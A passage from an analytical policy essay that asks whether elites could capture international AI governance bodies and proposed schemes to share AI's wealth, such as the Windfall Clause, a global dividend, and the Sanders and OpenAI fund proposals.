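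| More than two thirds originate from the Global North or hold a second nationality there | 17 to 19 of 40 by listed country, depending on how one classes South Korea and Russia; the list omits second nationalities |
| Most are affiliated with Northern institutions or multinational technology companies | At least 24 of 40 |

The claim about affiliation is accurate, but the claim about origins requires 27 members, so it is true only if at least eight of the others hold a second nationality in the North. They may, but the list does not show it.

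Counting members by where they live changes Africa's total the most. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, found that over half the panel is based in Europe and North America, including nine members in the United States. Eight members are African by the UN's count, but only three are based in Africa. According to their biographies, four of the eight are at universities in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States, and one of the three based in Africa runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. There is a similar but smaller gap among the people who write the UN's climate reports. Eco-Business' *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* reports that half of them are citizens of the Global South and 42 per cent work there.

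This is close to what Táíwò describes, since African scientists who come to the UN's attention have often studied or worked at a Northern university. Kherroubi Garcia nevertheless welcomes the panel, partly because people who emigrate keep much of what they knew. Some also keep working on their home country's problems. For example, the member from Burkina Faso, a professor in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Ouagadougou. Scientists who stay at home are not representative either. A computer scientist in Kampala is among the most educated people in Uganda, and any panel of scientists will consist of such people.

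*Envoy* also treats the Assembly vote as a warning. Of the UN's 193 member states, 72 did not vote, and according to the article, small island states and smaller African countries were disproportionately absent. The author takes this as quiet dissatisfaction, but missions with few diplomats may simply miss votes, and the tally is consistent with both explanations.

Company influence on the panel looks limited so far. Five members hold posts at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce or the Russian bank Sberbank. When the panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted both co-chairs making statements that few companies would have chosen. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Maria Ressa, a journalist,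 said the forces driving AI forward would not deliver its benefits. These remarks show that company members did not silence their colleagues, but are little evidence of who shaped the report's wording.

### A summit in Delhi and a dialogue in Geneva

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the latest in a series of international meetings that began in Britain in 2023. More than 90 countries signed its declaration, including China and the United States, according to Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. This shows broad consent, but a government can sign a declaration without having helped write it.

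India hosted the first of the AI summits to be held in the Global South. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, credits the summit with showing how those countries' needs can be made central to the agenda. Tech Policy Press also credits India with giving civil society groups and researchers from poorer countries more ways to take part, but says this did not give them meaningful influence over decisions, and that these summits often resemble trade shows.

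Nalwoga's *India AI Impact Summit* describes a stark gap in African representation at the summit, even though Africans had served in the working groups that prepared it. This is compatible with the South Centre's account, which is about the subjects that reached the agenda rather than who was there to discuss them. India is among the most powerful countries in the Global South. If it sets priorities for the whole group and African countries have little part in the result, that would be elite capture among states, with India in the schoolteacher's position. The evidence for this is thin, since nobody has shown that India's priorities differed from African ones in ways that harmed African countries.

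The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was much more inclusive on paper. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying it gave every country "a seat at the table". For many countries this was new. A commentary in China Daily says 118 countries take no part in the main AI governance initiatives outside the UN. More than 80 of those 118 must have sent delegations to Geneva, even if every absent country was among them.

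The entry rules filtered people in a way Táíwò would recognise. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* explains that non-governmental participants needed accreditation and that nobody could attend purely as an individual. Someone harmed by an AI system could therefore attend only through an organisation, although anyone could watch the broadcast online.

Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the concentration of power in a few technology companies among the issues raised at the Dialogue, and CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance* reports a joint statement by two coalitions on the same subject. If companies had controlled the agenda, they would probably have kept this subject off it. But the Dialogue produced a non-binding summary of discussions, which companies have little reason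 to resist.

### How much do companies influence AI policy?

Researchers have better evidence that companies influence AI policy than that they have captured it. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set a demanding test for capture, counting a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest and came about because industry influenced policymakers. Successful lobbying for a good law therefore doesn't count as capture.

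They listed 15 channels of influence and held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers discuss and how they frame them, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy such as lobbying and private meetings came up in 13, influence through academics in 10, and control of information in 9.

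Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about their influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed the older worry that large companies would seek strict rules to keep out competitors. Capture was also hard to test for, because interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and without agreement on the public interest it is hard to say when a policy violates it. The study describes an early period, when neither the United States, Britain nor the EU was enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI.

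Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more alarmed, and conclude in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. They drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. The researchers had shared 25 of the articles among themselves, and the other 75 came from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the EU AI Act negotiations. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. The most common justifications were that rules stifle innovation or amount to red tape.

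The list of mechanisms includes bribery and private meetings, but also hyping a technology and complaining of unfair treatment. An article in which an executive complains about regulation can therefore count, even if no official listens. Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not show whether these tactics changed any rules. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, the study therefore documented attempts at capture and conduct that might assist it.

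The counts also depend heavily on judgement and on the choice of articles. Two people read each article. Before discussing it, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 cases and had none in common in 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped labels they could not agree on. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles the researchers had shared but 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. News reports may well miss lobbying because much of it happens in private, so the lower figure does not measure how common lobbying is.

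Some scholars fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this channel more directly, using 2,664 public comments on 40 American regulatory proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than the rest, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone give companies control of the information.

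Companies may still get their way by other means, such as the meetings that Wei and colleagues' interviewees described. Citations also measure what regulators receive, not what they use. Tran and colleagues mention an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. They also excluded 10,452 short comments from their own sample as unlikely to contain much substance, and individuals had written about four fifths of these.

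### When companies consult the public

A company can also consult the people its products affect. Suppose it asks members of a marginalised group to help its image generator depict them better. The participants look through demeaning pictures and explain what is wrong with each. The company uses their knowledge to improve the product, keeps control of every later version, and can cite the exercise as proof that it listens. *Provocation* (2024) describes this as a transfer of expertise from communities to model owners, with no lasting control in return. The group may not benefit even if the pictures improve, because that depends on how other people use the tool.

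Participants can be co-opted even when the company listens to them. The company may adopt every suggestion about skin tones and never ask whether the group wants the product. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) names commercial output and legitimacy as the usual motives for such co-optation. Communities that organise themselves are also at risk. *Power to the People?* (2022) gives the example of volunteers who gathered and shared data for translating African languages. Companies could then use that data for their own benefit.

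Public bodies do something similar. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that American agencies have become very good at recording what communities say about AI without letting it constrain them. An institution can therefore do this without a profit motive, as long as it is free to choose what it does with what it hears.

Co-optation becomes elite capture in Táíwò's sense when the participants are unrepresentative and gain at the expense of those they speak for. A company that wants volunteers quickly will probably find people who speak its language, belong to an organisation and have time to spare, much as hurried aid agencies found village headmen. These papers do not measure whether such participants then serve themselves.

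### What would prove capture?

Defenders of technical bodies can reply that such bodies need experts, and experts are rarely typical of the public. *The urban right to AI* (2026) offers a sensible division of labour for AI in public spaces, in which residents decide the objectives and the acceptable risks, and experts work within those limits. This answers the objection that citizens know too little, but it also limits what expertise can justify. It justifies having a panel of scientists judge whether a system is reliable, but not having them decide how much unreliability a poor district should put up with.

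Imperfect inclusion may also be better than exclusion, as Táíwò concedes when he says that deference often improves on what it replaced. An African scientist at Princeton may know things about Senegal that nobody else on a panel knows. But giving a seat to someone unrepresentative can make it harder to argue for another seat.

The strongest reply is that a body's membership does not prove that anyone captured its decisions. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who warns that a rule that matches one group's preferences does not prove capture either. The group may have been right, or officials may have reached the same view independently.

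To show that companies captured a decision, researchers would need successive drafts, a record of who asked for each change, and evidence that the result harmed the public. They would also need to count the requests that failed. Birhane and colleagues cite one promising case, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which critics say became weaker with each draft until its human rights protections were optional. Researchers can find the changes by comparing the drafts, but they can't tell from the drafts whose requests led to them.

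Testing for capture by delegates requires a different comparison. In Indonesia, Alatas and colleagues compared village leaders with equally poor families. Researchers could likewise ask the African members of the UN panel, scientists working in the same countries, and a sample of the public there which problems AI policy should tackle first. If the members' priorities differed from those of the other groups, and the panel's advice followed those priorities to the members' advantage, this would strongly support Táíwò's theory. If all three groups had similar priorities, the members' unusual careers would matter much less.

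## Could elites capture schemes to share AI's wealth?

AI benefit-sharing means deliberate efforts to widen access to AI's economic or social benefits, especially across countries. It raises Platteau's problem because the money would reach poorer people through intermediaries. The sums could be far larger than those in any aid project, and the first intermediary might be a global fund or the American government.

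Four proposals for sharing AI's wealth have drawn particular attention. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggested that AI companies sign contracts to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the Windfall Trust, argues in *The Missing Institution* for a global dividend, a regular payment to individuals around the world. OpenAI proposed an American public wealth fund in April 2026, and in June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to transfer half the shares of large AI companies to the public. None of the four has been put into practice, so nobody can yet measure elite capture in them.

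| Scheme | Who pays, and when | Who controls the money | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign, in years when their profits exceed 0.1% of world output | A distributor named in the contract | Probably people worldwide |
| Global dividend | Undecided: AI companies, businesses that use AI, or governments | A global fund | Individuals, starting with the poorest communities |
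| OpenAI's fund | Undecided | Undecided | American citizens |
| Sanders's bill | Companies with at least $200 million in annual AI receipts, once | Seven commissioners | People in the United States |

### Sharing extraordinary profits

The Windfall Clause works like income tax. In the illustrative version, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest, for a total of $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profits.

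The thresholds are high partly because companies will more readily agree to give away money they don't expect to make. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, would have owed nothing that year.

O'Keefe and colleagues tried to close the obvious loopholes. A company could book its profits in a subsidiary, so the contract would cover the whole corporate group. It could also sell its AI business to a company that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit, so the seller's shareholders would lose unless the buyer paid at least the full value. But Yelizarova points out that companies can still shift, hide or reinvest profits and put off reaching a threshold indefinitely, and she thinks the Clause needs substantial redesign before anyone revives it. Heavy spending on research, for example, lowers reported profit while making a company more valuable. A payment based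 on stock-market value would be harder to avoid, since managers who pushed the share price down would anger their shareholders, but a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

The 2020 report also sketches one design for handing out the money, in which expert managers from several countries would fund projects that improve welfare. Several managers would have to approve each grant, none could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country, and no country could receive more than a set amount. Two managers could still agree to support each other's countries, but the report suggests anonymous voting, so that neither could check whether the other had kept the deal.

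Another design is a legal trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. Beneficiaries could in principle sue dishonest trustees, but $488 billion shared among 10 billion people is about $49 each, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. A third party with a contractual right to sue, which O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for the first design, would protect beneficiaries better.

### A stake in the companies

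OpenAI's proposed fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The proposal leaves open where the fund's money would come from. Gardels' *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* reports that OpenAI wants AI companies to settle jointly with policymakers where the starting money comes from, which would give the companies a say in how much they owe. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* dismisses them as marketing copy presented as policy.

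A more specific plan emerged in July 2026. Every leading American developer would put 5 per cent of its shares into a common fund, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*, which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI's contribution would be worth more than $40 billion. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier suggested an annual tax of 2.5 per cent of a company's value, payable in shares. That tax would raise as much as the 5 per cent plan in about two years and would continue after that.

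Sanders's bill goes much further. According to a summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies would hand over 50 per cent of their equity within 90 days. Companies with other businesses would have to split off the AI part, which would give them a strong incentive to classify their most profitable operations as something other than AI. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could come from one party. The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, in cash or through services such as health care and housing.

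*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, promises a first payment of more than $1,000 per person. A 5 per cent payout from a $7 trillion fund would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. The cash payments would therefore leave almost nothing from the payout for services, at least at first. Young AI companies also tend to reinvest their cash, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments, and it would lose votes with each sale.

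The Senate Finance Committee received the bill on 18 June, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

Sanders justifies the bill by saying that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", yet only people in the United States would benefit. Yelizarova uses almost the same premise to argue for paying everyone in the world. An American fund could therefore widen the gap between countries even if it were run honestly. Leaving foreigners out is not elite capture, though, because they are not among the bill's intended beneficiaries.

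### Following one payment

If a global fund divided the $488 billion payment equally among 10 billion people and sent each country's share to its government to pay residents, a country of 20 million people should receive $976 million. In the table below, the company understates its profit by a fifth, and each later step loses a tenth of what reaches it. These rates are invented.

| Where money could go missing | Example | Left for residents |
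|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Everyone follows the rules | $976 million |
| The definition of profit | The company reports $4 trillion, not $5 trillion | $576 million |
| The fund's board | Managers overpay firms run by their friends | $519 million |
| The choice of countries | The board diverts money to a favoured government | $467 million |
| The lists of recipients | Officials add people who do not exist | $420 million |
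| Contracts | A minister's cousin overcharges for delivering the payments | $378 million |

The company's accounting costs residents $400 million, about twice as much as the other four steps combined. Because the top slice of profit is charged at the highest rate, hiding a fifth of the profit cuts the payment by 41 per cent. This first loss is evasion rather than elite capture, since the company is not one of the intended beneficiaries. Lobbying for a loose definition of profit would be closer to regulatory capture. Shapland and colleagues' complaint that researchers study villages and neglect the top of the aid chain would apply even more strongly here.

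The last two steps take 19 per cent of the money that reaches the government, well above the 7.5 per cent of aid that Andersen and colleagues traced to offshore havens. If donor monitoring keeps the share of aid lost down, a dividend that arrives automatically might leak more, as oil income does.

Residents in the example still get $19 each, and they might reasonably prefer that to nothing. The Sahel villagers thanked their schoolteacher for a similar reason. Some loss is probably worth tolerating if stopping it would cost more than it saved, or would delay payments to people who need them now. The case for tolerating it is weaker if officials use the stolen money to win elections or bribe auditors, because they can then take more the next year.

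One advantage of a permanent dividend over an aid project is that it need not have a final instalment, which a leader could steal without consequences. But the fund can punish a dishonest government only by withholding money from its residents, and it may not be able to do that if they have a legal right to the dividend. Paying people directly, through bank accounts or mobile phones, would avoid this problem, although someone would still have to decide who was on the list of recipients.

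### Will governments share the money fairly?

Two recent reports on benefit-sharing concentrate on problems other than elite capture inside recipient countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists five main challenges: sharing may be unnecessary if AI spreads by itself, agreement may be impossible, sharing may spread dangerous capabilities, it may clash with the strategies of leading states, and powerful countries may use it to coerce weaker ones. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) sets out three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities.

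In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect inequality within countries to get more attention than inequality between them, because the incentives to address it are stronger. The comparison is plausible, since residents can vote against their own government but not against a foreign one. But governments may still share the money badly. In Bardhan and Mookherjee's model, elections give parties reasons to favour richer and better-informed voters. A government that relies on money from abroad also has less need to please its taxpayers.

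Alaska is a more favourable test because it is a stable democracy with a simple payment that residents know about. Its Permanent Fund has saved part of the state's oil revenue since 1976 and paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The constitution lets the state invest the fund's principal but not spend it, which has protected the savings well. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, puts the fund at $91 billion.

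The dividend has much weaker protection. As Yelizarova explains, residents have no ownership rights in the fund, and the state can cut or pause payments when its budget is short. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Payments have varied from more than $3,200 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. The money withheld generally pays for public services, so a cut is not theft. But a cut takes the same amount per person from rich and poor families, whereas an income tax, which Alaska does not have, would take more from the rich. Politicians can therefore favour wealthier residents without breaking any rule.

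Norway's much larger oil fund is a weaker comparison because it saves for current and future generations and does not send each resident a cheque, so it has no list of recipients to corrupt. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a Native American tribe, comes closer to what Yelizarova wants. It pays members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects the payments. Children's shares stay in trust until adulthood. A firm entitlement makes it harder for leaders to divert the money, but it also makes membership more valuable, which gives more power to whoever controls the membership roll.

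The US federal government has not yet made comparable rules. Schena counts 30 deals, worth $27 billion, in which the Trump administration has taken stakes in companies since January 2025. The income goes to the government with no specified use. If the government took stakes in AI companies on the same terms, no rule would direct the proceeds to people who had lost their jobs to AI.

### Money or computing power?

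Dennis and colleagues describe three ways to share AI's benefits, not all of which involve money. Companies and governments can share the resources needed to build AI, such as computing power, data and skilled staff. They can share access to finished systems, for example through apps or freely downloadable models. Or they can share the proceeds, as the four schemes above would.

Computing power is harder than cash for an official to hide abroad, but it is easier to capture in other ways. A farmer can spend $19, but she can't do much with an hour on an advanced chip. The people who can use it work in universities, technology companies and ministries, so most of the direct benefit would go to an educated elite even if everyone followed the rules. Others would gain only if those users built something helpful, such as a crop-disease app in a local language. A government might also use the chips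 to monitor its critics.

Cash is also easier to check than computing time. If a government announces that every adult will receive $19, each adult can tell whether it arrived, but nobody knows how many hours of computing a village should get. Access to finished AI systems falls somewhere between the two. One person's use of a free model leaves plenty for others, but people without electricity, a phone or a reliable connection gain little from it.

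Gifts in kind also suit the giver. OpenAI's research grants for its policy ideas offer up to $100,000 in cash but up to $1 million in credit for its own models. Credit probably costs a company less than its face value and may create future customers. O'Keefe and colleagues would let companies count such gifts towards what they owe only if the recipients had asked for them. This rule is sensible, but it would not help much if the officials asking stood to gain themselves.

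Cash looks like the better default for poor households. Donated computing power makes more sense when a country wants to develop its own AI industry, but it should come with a record of who uses it.

### Rivalry between donors

The United States and China both want foreign governments to adopt their technology. Wiaterek and Snoeij compare this rivalry to the way donors compete for influence through foreign aid. If Platteau is right that competing donors relax their conditions, a government offered chips by both countries could refuse to say who would use them. This is an inference from aid theory, and no study has tested it on AI deals.

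Rivalry between the US and China might weaken some conditions on benefit-sharing and strengthen others. Dennis and colleagues expect leading states to use benefit-sharing to enforce export controls, among other aims. The US government may therefore insist on checking that its chips have not reached China, but care little whether they help anyone outside the recipient country's capital. Inspections to locate the chips could also reveal something about who benefits from them, but only if someone published the results.

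Wiaterek and Snoeij ask whether a country with a large market, such as India, could bargain on behalf of poorer ones. It would probably get better terms than they could alone, but it would also be another intermediary, and the countries it represented would need a way to replace it. A single global fund would avoid competition between donors, but governments dissatisfied with its conditions could still seek a separate deal with the United States or China.

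### Should the public own the companies?

A government that owns shares in AI companies gains from their profits while it regulates them. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that the government would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. A safety rule that cut OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by a tenth would cost a public fund about $4 billion if it held 5 per cent of the company, and $43 billion if it held half. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would also have a reason never to let the companies fail. Sanders's bill bars the fund from bailing them out, but Congress could pay for a bailout with other money.

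This conflict of interest is real, but governments already have it because they take a share of profits through corporation tax. Ownership could also bring control. Sanders wants the commissioners to use their votes to block harmful decisions. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. O'Keefe and colleagues preferred shares without votes, partly to avoid legal problems, and accepted that this would leave AI under private control.

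Under Sanders's bill, seven commissioners would hold the votes and would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These goals will often conflict, and a commissioner who sided with the companies could usually cite one of them as the reason. Another proposal in the 2020 report, a "Sovereign Automation Fund", would give votes directly to the public, who could not sell them. The fund would be harder for a few insiders to capture, although most people would know little about the decisions, and companies could spend heavily to persuade them.

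The case for acting early is that a company with trillions of dollars could defeat a later attempt to tax it. Yelizarova adds that shares give the public a legal claim that is harder to evade than a promise to share profits. But nobody knows which companies will end up with the money. They might be chipmakers, or businesses that replace their staff with AI. OpenAI's plan to invest across the economy deals with this uncertainty better than Sanders's focus on AI companies.

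Early ownership also fails if people can easily sell their shares. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many needed cash and did not understand what the vouchers were worth, so they sold them cheaply to brokers, and ownership ended up with a few oligarchs. Yelizarova thinks Czechoslovakia did better because it explained its vouchers to the public. But many Czechs handed theirs to investment funds, and some fund managers then stripped the companies of their assets. A public fund that nobody can sell avoids the Russian outcome, but it still needs managers, who could abuse their control as some Czech fund managers did.
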